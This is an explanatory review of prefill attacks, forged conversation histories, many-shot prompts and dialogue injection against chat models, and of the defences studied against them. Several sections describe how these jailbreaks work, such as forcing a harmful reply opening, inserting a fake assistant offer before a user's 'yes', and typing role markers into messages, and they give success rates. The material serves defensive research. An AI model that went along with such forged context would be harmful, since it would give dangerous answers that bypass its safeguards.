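# Defences That Stop Prefilled or Fabricated Context From Producing Harmful Answers

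## How does text already in the context lead a model into a harmful answer?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies train their chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past this training. Many jailbreaks disguise the request. Others state it plainly but change the surrounding text so that the model appears to have agreed already. The attacker writes the opening words of the reply, invents earlier replies, or fills the prompt with examples of an assistant that complies. Researchers and AI companies have built defences against these attacks, some inside the model and some around it.

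### One stream of text

A chat model processes a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, and all it does is continue that sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running open models, explains how the sequence is built. The software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model's replies. Many newer systems add "tool" for outside material such as web pages. A chat template converts this list into one stream of text, usually with special marker tokens to show where each role's words begin and end. The markers are a convention learned in training. Two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and either would perform much worse with the other's.

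Most models' chat templates end with a marker that opens an assistant turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A reply is therefore a continuation that the model has learned to write after this marker. The model has no separate record of which earlier words it produced.

Role markers also have less effect inside the model than their designers intended. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers of five different roles and trained simple classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then put a short conversation about gardening, including the model's own reasoning, entirely inside user markers. The classifiers still gave the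 reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text. That was one conversation and one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but text in a user's style gave a similar result in other models when the researchers labelled it as tool output. Someone who can enter text only as the user can therefore still write words that the model processes much as if they came from another role.

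### Why a forced beginning works

A prefill is text placed at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Let $x$ be the request and $M$ the model. In normal use the model draws each reply token $y_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on the request and on the reply so far, $P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. In a prefill attack the attacker fixes the first $k$ reply tokens, $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and the model starts sampling only at token $k+1$:

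$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

The right-hand side of the formula does not distinguish tokens that the attacker supplied from tokens that the model would have sampled itself. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) gives almost the same formula but includes the template's markers in the conditioning text. This matters for defence because the marker that opens the assistant's turn comes after the request and before the first forced word, so the model's state at that marker still reflects only the request.

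Safety training mostly did not teach models to refuse once a harmful answer has begun. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) give a convincing explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and measured, token by token, how far the predictions of safety-trained models differed from those of their base models. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Training had mainly changed how replies begin. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests.

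Two further tests support this reading. The Llama-2-7B base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests with no forced opening, and to 2.1% when the researchers forced its reply to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". When they forced harmful openings on the safety-trained models, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the number of forced tokens grew. Qi and colleagues attribute this pattern to training. People who write example answers do not write refusals that start with half of a harmful recipe. Reinforcement learning, the later stage, scores replies that the model generates, and by then those replies almost never begin harmfully. So neither stage trains the model to refuse after the kind of harmful opening that a prefill attack supplies.

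Those models date from 2023 and early 2024, but newer research has found the same weakness in a standard method of safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly models suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th token. Suppression averaged 3.3 on the paper's scale after standard training and 9.0 after a staged curriculum, and the models trained in stages also resisted prefills better. Yang and colleagues found that the internal activity associated with refusal faded during the attack as the forced text went on.

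### Who can write which text

Prefilling began as a product feature. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it to developers who send requests to the company's hosted models through its API, as a way to skip preambles or enforce an output format. Anthropic has since withdrawn it from some models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did not support prefills, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a prefill sent to Claude Haiku 5.5, released that October, can return an error. Some other providers' APIs still accept prefills. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can prefill it without a provider's permission. Hugging Face's library has a setting that makes a model continue a half-written assistant message, and a related setting lets the user begin the model's reasoning.

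A fabricated history consists of earlier assistant turns that the model never wrote. Many hosted systems keep no memory between requests, so the customer's software resends the whole conversation each time and can change it. In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) inserted an invented assistant turn that had already begun discussing a forbidden subject and offered to continue, then accepted the offer. They tried eleven tasks on eighteen models, up to five times each, and only the two Llama 2 models refused throughout. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, some newer Claude models now reject certain altered histories, but this measure is aimed at people who copy the company's models rather than at jailbreaks.

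An attacker needs no special access to send a many-shot prompt, which is one long message containing many examples, or shots, of an assistant answering harmful questions, followed by the real question. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports tests with up to 256 shots. Models still refused after a handful, but past a certain number, harmful answers became steadily more common. The increase followed the same kind of power law that describes how models improve at harmless tasks when given more examples. Anthropic attributes the effect to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. That would also explain why larger models, which tend to learn better from examples, often gave harmful answers after fewer shots.

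| | Visitor to a chat site | API customer | Holder of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | No | Where the provider allows it | Yes |
| Fabricated history | Only by imitating turns inside a message | Usually | Yes |
| Many-shot prompt | Yes, if the site accepts long messages | Yes | Yes |

### How often prefills succeed

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as decided by a stated judge, usually another model. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, February 2026), from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, reports the broadest measurement of prefill attacks. It covers 50 open-weight models from six providers and 23 prefill strategies, none tailored to a particular model. The main test used 179 unambiguously harmful requests, with a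 focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The best single strategy, used on every request, succeeded on 74% of requests against GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% against Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next Instruct. For nearly every model, at least one strategy worked on close to 100% of requests. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant of the large recent models, but attacks still succeeded on 75% of requests.

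Prefilling is not the only cause of these figures. When the researchers made each request 115 times with no prefill, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The GPT-OSS result comes from an attack that put an empty reasoning stage before the forced answer. Prefills placed in the reasoning stage itself got harmful answers from the larger GPT-OSS model on only 25% of requests, even with every strategy allowed. That resistance seems real but limited, since a prefill tailored to the model's own habits reached 92.2%. Tailoring also raised the best single-strategy rate against Qwen3-Next Thinking by 22.4 points, to 54.8%.

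A generic friendly opening succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average across six large models, while the strongest strategy succeeded on 73.7%. The generic opening alone is therefore an easy test of a defence.

Struppek and colleagues compared small and large models within five families and found similar vulnerability at every size, except in one Qwen3 family, where the larger models were more vulnerable. They suspect that training data and safety training matter more than the number of parameters. The attacks sometimes make a model's answers worse. With its reasoning stage left empty, GPT-OSS-120B lost between 10 and 54 percentage points on a mathematics test under almost all the strategies. But this loss offers little protection, because many harmful requests call for facts more than reasoning.

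### What a defence has to change

Decoupling the context from the answer means making the answer depend on the request and not on whether the model seems to have started complying. In the notation above, the harmfulness of the continuation should vary with $x$ and hardly at all with $\hat{y}_{1:k}$. The context should still shape the answer in other ways. For example, a model should follow the format of a harmless prefill that begins a data file, and it should learn from examples in a prompt, which are one of the main ways people instruct models.

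Recovery training teaches a model to return to refusing after a harmful beginning. Qi and colleagues trained on written examples that start harmfully and end in a refusal. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restarts a reasoning model from its own unsafe, unfinished reasoning and rewards a safe ending. Decoupling instead aims to stop the harmful beginning from influencing the model, or to block its effect through an outside intervention, without relying on the model to correct itself midway.

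Any defence can make a model safe by making it useless, so researchers report losses in usefulness alongside the attack success rate (ASR). XSTest measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with 250 safe prompts, many worded to resemble dangerous ones. MT-Bench tests conversational ability with 80 two-turn questions graded by a strong language model. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

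Defences can act in five places. A provider can protect the record of the conversation, by keeping it on its own servers or signing it, so that a customer cannot insert a turn the model never wrote. Developers can train a model on an instruction hierarchy, which gives each role a set authority and determines whose instructions the model follows when they conflict. They can also alter the weights in other ways, for instance by training on many-shot prompts or by adding circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's processing once it represents harmful output. Whoever runs the model can edit its activations as it runs to restore a refusal that the forced text has weakened. A separate classifier can read the prompt and the reply and block the answer regardless of what the main model does.

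Which defences work depends largely on who runs the model. A user who runs an open-weight model writes the entire context, so a protected record of the conversation offers no defence. That user can also switch off outside filters, as Struppek and colleagues point out, and leave out any editing of activations. Changes to the weights remain in the downloaded model, but a determined user can reverse them. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps.

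## Can a system record who really wrote each part of the conversation?

Customers can forge conversation histories because many APIs rely on the customer's software to resend the whole conversation with each request. Providers chose this "stateless" design because it is efficient and easy to scale. If the customer changes one of the assistant's earlier turns, the server has no original to compare it with, so it places the altered text between the assistant's markers and passes it to the model.

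Russinovich and Salem named their attack on this gap the Context Compliance Attack. It needs only an API that accepts a conversation history, not access to the model's weights or a search for special wording. They checked every output by hand and found that most tasks succeeded on the first of five tries. Both Llama 3.1 models produced all eleven kinds of restricted content, while OpenAI's o1 produced six. But the paper reports no comparison without the forged turn, and a few of the tasks were mild, such as a foul-mouthed rant about inflation. Some models might have written that on a plain request. The results therefore show that forged turns work on many models, but not how much the forgery contributed.

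A provider can receive a forged conversation history even if it doesn't accept history from its customers. A chat site uses the chat template to join the user's message to the rest of the conversation, so the model can process a message containing the template's markers as several turns by different speakers. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Injection Attack*, compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. With ten attempts per request, their attacks succeeded on 89% of the harmful requests in a standard test set against Llama-3.1-8B and on 82% against GPT-4o. One of their methods presents a forced opening as an earlier assistant turn, which lets an attacker use a prefill on systems that don't accept them.

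Keeping the template secret gives little protection. Most developers build on models whose templates are public, and Meng and colleagues describe a way to work out which public template a system uses. Changing the template can make the model perform worse. When Meng and colleagues retrained Google's small Gemma-2-2B model to use Llama 3's template, its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, fell from 41.2 to 28.8. They used only 10,000 training examples, so a company with more data might see a smaller drop.

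### Keeping or signing the history

One of the two remedies Russinovich and Salem propose is for the provider to store the conversation itself and accept only the user's new message, so the customer cannot rewrite earlier turns. They object to the cost of storing every user's history.

Anthropic now offers something close to this. According to its release notes, it introduced "message threads" as a beta feature in November 2026. The API keeps the conversation on the server, and each later request contains only the new messages. Anthropic presents the feature as a way to send smaller requests and get faster replies. It is optional, so a customer who wants to forge a turn can still send full histories. A thread also expires five minutes after its last request, and the customer's software then has to supply the history again.

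The other remedy is a cryptographic signature, which needs no stored conversations. A simple version works as follows. The server holds a secret key $k$. After the reply $a_t$ to the user's message $u_t$, it computes a short code over everything so far:

$$\sigma_t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(u_1, a_1, \dots, u_t, a_t)$$

The server sends the code $\sigma_t$ to the customer with the reply. The customer returns the code with the next request, and the server recomputes it from the history it receives. Any change to the history produces a different code, and the customer cannot calculate the right one without $k$. The code has to cover the whole conversation, because if the server signed each reply separately, a customer could place a genuine reply under a question the model never answered.

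Anthropic's preserved thinking check works in a similar way, although the company built it to deter people from copying its models. Newer Claude models return their reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which customers send back with later requests. The API now verifies that the system prompt, tools and messages before a block have not changed since the model produced it, and returns an error if they have. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but on four slightly older models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

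The check leaves a large gap in protection against forged history. A customer can choose to have the affected blocks removed, and the altered request then goes through. If a forged history contains no thinking blocks, the API has nothing to verify.

The check shows how a full signature scheme would burden developers. Many programs rewrite earlier turns for legitimate reasons. They summarise old messages to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through. Anthropic warns that such programs may need adjustment, and has built replacements that do some of this work on its own servers. A provider that signed every turn would have to offer similar replacements or reject requests from many ordinary programs.

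### Refusing prefills

A provider can also reject any request that ends with an unfinished assistant message, as Anthropic does on its Claude 4.6 models. A June 2026 post on a Google developer forum, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, reproduces the error, which includes the sentence "The conversation must end with a user message." Older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted prefills, but Anthropic plans to retire that model from its API on 30 November 2026. The company's release notes give no reason for dropping prefills from Claude Haiku 5.5, so it is unclear whether safety was the motive.

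The rule quoted in the error message applies only to the last message. A request can contain any number of forged assistant turns and still end with a user message, as the Context Compliance Attack does. Withdrawing prefills therefore blocks the most direct route but leaves the stateless history open to forgery.

Removing prefilling costs developers some useful functions. They could start a reply with an opening bracket to make the model write JSON, a common data format, or send back a reply that had hit its length limit so that the model would finish it. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, the developer ProAndMax complains that Anthropic gave no deprecation period, and offers a small program that turns the prefill into an instruction in the system prompt. This matters for safety because the model can refuse an instruction to begin in a certain way, whereas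 a prefill would already be part of its own reply.

Providers have also built replacements for prefilling. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes a setting that makes a reply conform to a JSON schema, which specifies the fields it must contain. The setting supports only JSON schemas and cannot enforce some details, such as limits on numerical values. Developers could also fix a reply's format by forcing the model to call a particular tool, but according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model rejects forced tool calls and developers should use a strict schema instead. None of these replacements resumes a reply that stopped halfway.

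### Removing role markers from user text

Forged turns inside a user's message depend on markers, which a server can remove or disable. In most templates, each marker has its own token. The server can delete any string in the user's text that is spelled like a marker, or encode it as ordinary characters so that the real marker token appears only where the server placed it. Either method takes almost no computing, but deletion alters legitimate messages, such as a programmer's question about chat templates.

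The weakness of this remedy is that removing markers leaves the style of the text unchanged, and models partly infer roles from style. When Ye and colleagues removed every marker from their gardening conversation, their classifiers still gave the reasoning passages an 83% probability of being the model's reasoning, against 85% with correct markers. They also attacked models with user text that imitated a model's reasoning. The attack succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% after another model had rephrased the same argument in a different style.

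Many-shot prompts provide another test. In its 2024 study Anthropic described the effect of $n$ examples with the formula

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ shots})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left-hand side falls as a harmful answer becomes more likely. $C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ sets how quickly more examples help the attacker, and $K$ is a floor. When $K$ is zero, the relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with an intercept that depends on $C$ and a slope that depends on $\alpha$.

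The researchers tested whether the attack needed the real user and assistant labels by swapping them, translating them into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". They used prompts designed to make a model insult its user. All three changes shifted the intercept substantially but hardly affected the slope.

The formula shows why the slope matters more. Suppose a defence raises $C$ to $C'$ and leaves $\alpha$ alone, with $K$ at zero. The attacker gets back to the old success rate by increasing the number of examples from $n$ to $n'$, where

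$$\frac{n'}{n} = \left(\frac{C'}{C}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling $C$ would force the attacker to use four times as many examples. That is a real obstacle if the system has a short limit on message length, but a weak one if it accepts whole books. In Anthropic's test, the unusual labels did not increase the number of examples the attacker needed. They seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had never included such labels.

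The study also found a likely reason why invented labels work. Over many examples, the model's internal representations of these labels came to resemble those of the real user and assistant labels. The model seems to learn the labels' roles from the pattern of the text. A server that removes known markers will still miss some ways of writing a dialogue, but removal may be worthwhile as part of a defence that includes fine-tuning.

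### Marking roles inside the model

Markers are a weak signal partly because there are few of them. A long document may have one marker at its start and another at its end, with thousands of unlabelled tokens between them. Some researchers therefore attach the role to every token, in a form that nobody can reproduce by typing.

The usual place to do this is the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model. In an ordinary model, a given word has the same embedding whoever wrote it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second, learned vector that depends on the role:

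$$e_m = E^{\text{Tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{Seg}}[h_m]$$

Here $x_m$ is the token at position $m$ and $h_m$ is its role (system, user, data or model output). "Data" means outside material, such as a web page, which the model should use but not obey. The method adds only four vectors to the model's parameters.

The most relevant test of role vectors put a forged reply inside the data, followed by a new instruction. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters resisted this attack 4.81% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 40.38% of the time with the role vectors. Its AlpacaEval score hardly changed, at 72.76 and 72.13. Training on examples of attacks had a larger effect, raising resistance to 70.19% without role vectors and to 100% with them, although specially made marker tokens also reached 100%. The role vectors added more when the attacks were unlike the training examples.

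Wu and colleagues also checked for over-refusal with 691 harmless prompts. The share the model answered rose by about 10% with one training set and fell slightly with two others. They tested only single exchanges, on models with 8 and 13 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that the method gives limited protection against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a fixed transformation instead of the learned vector used by Wu and colleagues. They leave instruction embeddings unchanged and rotate data embeddings by 90 degrees, by splitting each embedding into pairs of numbers and turning each pair $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. This adds no parameters. They fine-tuned six models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on about 52,000 harmless examples and no attacks.

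The test placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. Rotation raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over the same models with ordinary markers, with little change in general usefulness for most of them. For attacks hidden in text, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. The gains were smaller for attacks typed directly by the user, with reductions of about nine points on two benchmarks and none on another.

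Two further tests suggest that the rotation itself causes the improvement. Simple classifiers could perfectly distinguish instructions from data at the model's first layer and every layer after it. When the researchers gave hidden instructions the unrotated embedding, the model followed them almost twice as often.

The two papers disagree about learned role vectors. Zverev and colleagues repeated the method of Wu and colleagues and found no consistent gain. On the same Llama 2 model and a benchmark taken from the earlier paper, attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time without role vectors and 44.2% with them. The baseline model in the later study had special marker tokens and a prompt explaining which text was data, so it may have been harder to improve on. Zverev and colleagues also found that the learned vectors separated instructions from data perfectly at first, but that in later layers the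 separation fell back to roughly the level of an ordinary model, which may explain the lack of a consistent gain. The evidence for rotation looks stronger, though it comes mainly from its inventors' own tests.

### Do models use the role at all?

A model can pass tests of this kind without learning what a role is. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on examples meant to teach it to prioritise system instructions over user instructions. They then added a sentence telling the model to ignore its restrictions, sometimes to the user's message and sometimes to the system prompt. A model that respected roles would react differently in the two cases. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 100% and 74%. The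 training seems to have taught the model to react to the sentence's wording, whoever wrote it.

To find out what models learn instead of roles, researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples and tested it on attacks from online games in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a secret or approve a password. The training helped, but part of the improvement came from two shortcuts.

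One shortcut was the type of task. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's answers stayed much the same, because it followed whichever text resembled the instructions in its training data. Adding swapped examples to the training data largely corrected this. The other shortcut was position. The model treated the text nearest the start of the conversation as the privileged instruction. Placing a few general sentences before the real instruction cut the model's success on one test from 100% to below 50%. Meaningless filler had a similar effect, and so did changing only the numbers that encode each token's position.

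Wang and colleagues then used those position numbers to signal each token's role. If the last system token has position $k$, the first user token gets position $k + 1 + d$, where the gap $d$ is 256 or 512. The table shows the share of attacks that Llama-3-8B-Instruct resisted.

| Attack | No extra training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Trained marker tokens | Position gap | Exchanged examples added, no gap |
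|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract a secret by asking for a summary | 10% | 90% | 93% | 85% | 94% |
| Extract a secret by telling the model to ignore its instructions | 0% | 86% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| Extract the system prompt | 4% | 33% | 35% | 62% | 96% |
| Force an approval | 4% | 33% | 32% | 37% | 72% |

Training the marker tokens made almost no difference. The position gap helped most against extraction of the system prompt, but it slightly weakened one other defence and lowered accuracy on ordinary password checks by one or two percentage points. Better training data helped more than the gap, but the researchers argue that developers who patch one shortcut at a time will keep finding new ones.

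These experiments all concern instructions that arrive in the wrong place. A forged assistant turn sent through an API is a different problem, because the server labels it as the assistant's. Role vectors would then mark it as model output, strengthening the false label. Marking roles inside the model can prevent a user's text from passing as the assistant's only if the server assigns the labels correctly, so the server still needs stored or signed history.

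### What authentic history cannot prevent

None of these measures restricts the user of an open-weight model, who writes the whole context and assigns the roles. Russinovich and Salem suggest building signature checks into such models so that they reject any history without a valid signature. This seems unlikely to stop a determined user. A model running on the user's own computer would have to sign its replies there, so the user could obtain the key. The user could also delete the check from the software.

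Verifying who wrote each turn has limits even on a well-run server, because a genuine turn can be harmful. If another kind of jailbreak obtains one harmful answer, the server will store or sign it like any other, and it will be part of the context for the next request. Russinovich and Salem noticed that a system that had given out restricted information on a topic could become more likely to reveal related details. A many-shot prompt typed into a single message is also authentic, since the user did write it. A model can use a record of authorship to recognise that the examples came from the user, but it still needs training on how much weight to give them.

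## Does an instruction hierarchy stop earlier assistant text from steering the answer?

Recording who wrote each part of a conversation helps only if the model treats the parts differently. Training on an instruction hierarchy teaches the model to do this when instructions conflict. Developers designed this training for text that contains instructions, such as a web page with an instruction to forward someone's emails. A forged assistant turn rarely contains an instruction, but makes it look as if the assistant has already agreed to help.

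### The original proposal

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared chat models to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights, because the models often gave a sentence on a web page the same priority as the developer's instructions. An outsider could therefore override the developer. They proposed ranking the developer's system message first, followed by the user's messages, the model's own outputs and, last, the output of tools such as web search.

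The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction unless it is out of line with a higher-ranked one. Suppose a system message sets up a car sales assistant. If the user asks for replies in Spanish, the model can satisfy both instructions, and Wallace and colleagues call the user's instruction "aligned". If the user tells the assistant to sell a car for one dollar, the instruction is "misaligned", and the model should ignore it, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

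The researchers built training examples for both aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, a language model wrote requests with several parts, such as a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them up. The researchers placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the target model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. For misaligned instructions, they used a method they call context ignorance, which trains the target model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. For example, a system message may ask for the main verbs in a text that contains an order to greet the user. The right answer lists the verbs, including those in the order. To get realistic attacks on web browsing, the researchers trained another model to write injected instructions that confused the target model.

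After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against attempts to extract its system message improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, even though Wallace and colleagues had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data. The model also sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests, which they expected more data to fix.

The training data covered attacks in user messages and in search results, but the paper describes no examples with a misaligned instruction in one of the model's own earlier turns. So the hierarchy gave assistant text a rank, but no training specifically taught the model to apply it.

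### Where the rankings put the assistant's words

Later researchers agree that the system message outranks the user, but they disagree about earlier assistant text. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, ranks "conversation history" below the user's message and above tool output. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) defines the same order, but one of its experimental prompts gives the assistant the same rank as tools. *Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts chat history in the lowest of three levels, alongside tool results and documents. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does not assign model outputs a level.

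Companies publish rankings too. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has five levels of authority, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) list in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*: root, system, developer, user and guideline. According to He and colleagues, tool outputs have no authority by default. Neither summary gives a level to the assistant's earlier replies, which fits the view that those replies can inform the model but not instruct it. Anthropic's hierarchy for Claude is related but explicitly non-strict, according to He and colleagues, so a higher rank does not automatically settle every conflict.

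### Why a precedent is different from an instruction

Kariyappa and Suh write the hierarchy as a calculation, which helps to show what a forged turn does to it. Let $\mathcal{I}(C)$ be the set of instructions in a context $C$, and let $\ell_i$ be the rank of the source of instruction $i$. The instructions the model should follow are

$$\mathcal{A}(C) = \mathcal{I}(C) \setminus \{\, i : \text{some } j \in \mathcal{I}(C) \text{ has } \ell_j \succ \ell_i \text{ and conflicts with } i \,\}$$

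In words, the model drops any instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one and follows the rest.

Suppose an attacker inserts an assistant turn in which the model appears to have answered a harmful question. The turn contains no instruction, so it adds nothing to $\mathcal{I}(C)$, and $\mathcal{A}(C)$ stays the same. It can still change the model's behaviour by setting a precedent, as the examples in many-shot prompts do, though they contain no instructions either. The instruction ranking does not cover precedents, so a model could rank every instruction correctly and still give the harmful answer.

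The hierarchy can still help. If $\mathcal{A}(C)$ contains a rule against the answer, the answer breaks that rule whatever led the model to it, and a model that always obeyed $\mathcal{A}(C)$ would refuse. The argument shows only that a correct ranking is not enough, since the model also has to act on it while the context steers it toward the answer.

A forged offer complicates the argument because it can help create an instruction. Kariyappa and Suh point out that the same text can be information in one context and an instruction in another. An email asking for a release date is just information when the user wants a summary of the inbox, but it implies an instruction to reveal the date when the user has told the model to respond to new emails. In the Context Compliance Attack described earlier, the forged offer likewise turns the user's "yes", which requests nothing by itself, into a request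 with the user's authority.

A pharmacy's chatbot might have a system message that forbids advice on doses above the printed limit. If the site keeps the conversation in the visitor's browser, a visitor can insert a forged assistant turn that offers to work out such a dose, then reply "yes". The answer to expect depends on how the model treats the forged turn.

| Treatment of earlier assistant text | What the offer is | What "yes" means | Predicted answer |
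|---|---|---|---|
| It ranks below the user | A low-ranked proposal | A user's request for the dose | Refusal, because the system rule outranks both |
| It has no rank and serves only as information | A record of what the assistant said | A user's request for the dose | Refusal, because the system rule outranks the user |
| The model ignores it | Nothing | Nothing | A question about what the user wants |
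| It is one consideration in a non-strict ranking | Possible evidence that the rule has exceptions | A user's request for the dose | Probably refusal, though the offer might count in the user's favour |
| The model continues the pattern, without applying a ranking | The start of an answer | A cue to go on | The dose |

Under every strict ranking, the model withholds the dose from the visitor. The position of assistant text in the ranking hardly matters, because the system rule outranks the whole exchange. The last row shows the outcome the hierarchy is meant to prevent, which the ranking alone cannot rule out.

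Without the system rule, the user's "yes" may be the highest-ranked instruction in the conversation. Wallace and colleagues observe that jailbreaks often conflict with no earlier instruction, because they attack behaviour that the model learned in training. In such cases, the hierarchy favours refusal only if the model ranks its provider's rules above everything in the context, even when the context doesn't state them. The Model Spec's root level seems to serve this purpose.

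A prefill is even harder for an instruction hierarchy to stop, because the forced words come after the user's request and the model must choose the next word with no new instruction to rank. Hierarchy training may be as shallow as the safety training that Qi and colleagues examined, unless some of its examples start partway through a reply.

### Could training teach a model to discount its history?

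There is a good reply to this argument. Training does not have to respect the difference between an instruction and a precedent. Context ignorance teaches a model to answer as if it had not seen a misaligned instruction, and developers could use the same method on forged turns. Let $h$ be a forged turn, $C$ the rest of the conversation, and $y^*$ the answer the model gives without $h$. The training would minimise

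$$-\log P_M(y^* \mid C, h)$$

This quantity falls as the model becomes more likely to give its original answer despite the forged turn, whether $h$ contains an order, an offer or an example.

A model cannot ignore all earlier assistant text, because a request such as "make it shorter" refers to the previous reply. Wallace and colleagues faced the same problem with lower-ranked instructions. A model that never followed them would resist injected orders but would be much worse at following legitimate ones. A training set would therefore need harmful earlier replies for the model to disregard and ordinary ones for it to use. The model would have to distinguish them by content, because the server labels both as the assistant's. It might also learn a shortcut, as Wang and colleagues' models did when they learned an instruction's position instead of its role.

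IHEval's multi-turn task comes close to testing this. Zhang and colleagues supplied the first assistant reply instead of having the tested model write it, and the model had to follow formatting rules in the system message. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 86.5 out of 100 when a single message held all the instructions, and 51.0 when lower-ranked instructions conflicted with the system message. Those conflicting instructions came from the user's messages, so the drop does not show how much the supplied reply contributed.

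The reply may have contributed little. All six models in the main results scored higher under conflict in the multi-turn task than in the single-turn version. Mistral Large scored 60.0 with the extra turn and 25.2 without it, and GPT-4o scored 49.5 in the single-turn version. Some multi-turn examples put the conflicting instruction only in the first turn, which may have made them easier.

Yang and colleagues trained models on conflicts between system, user and tool instructions and then ran the same multi-turn task. One form of their training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score under conflict from 20.3 to 38.7, and Qwen3-4B's from 26.6 to 36.6. So hierarchy training can carry over to longer conversations, but the result does not isolate the effect of assistant text. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) released IH-Challenge, a training dataset meant to strengthen both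 the hierarchy and resistance to injected instructions. The IH-Challenge examples that Kariyappa and Suh used put the attack in a user message.

A direct test would run two versions of each conversation on a model before and after hierarchy training. In one, a forged assistant offer would come before the user's "yes", and in the other, the user would make the same request outright, with no forged turn. If training reduced harmful answers only in the second version, the model would have learned to resist direct requests but not to discount earlier assistant text. A third version, with a harmless offer and a "yes", would show whether the model still used its history normally. Neither Kariyappa and Suh's tests nor the many-tier tests make this comparison, because the turns that Kariyappa and Suh insert are harmless and every conflict in the many-tier benchmark lies inside a single message.

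### Long conversations and the gap between knowing and obeying

Kariyappa and Suh studied how well models follow a system rule as a conversation grows. They inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system message and a later user message that conflicted with it. At each length, they used 541 examples about formatting rules and 1,860 about safety, such as attempts to extract a secret. They tested Google's Gemma-4-31B, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

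Longer conversations generally led to more violations, especially of formatting rules. In a small separate test, the system message told Gemma to respond only in English, and the user then asked for French. Gemma followed the system message 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. The inserted exchanges were presumably in English, so copying their pattern would have helped Gemma obey. Distance alone seems to have weakened the rule, so a forged history can make a model less likely to follow its system message simply by being long.

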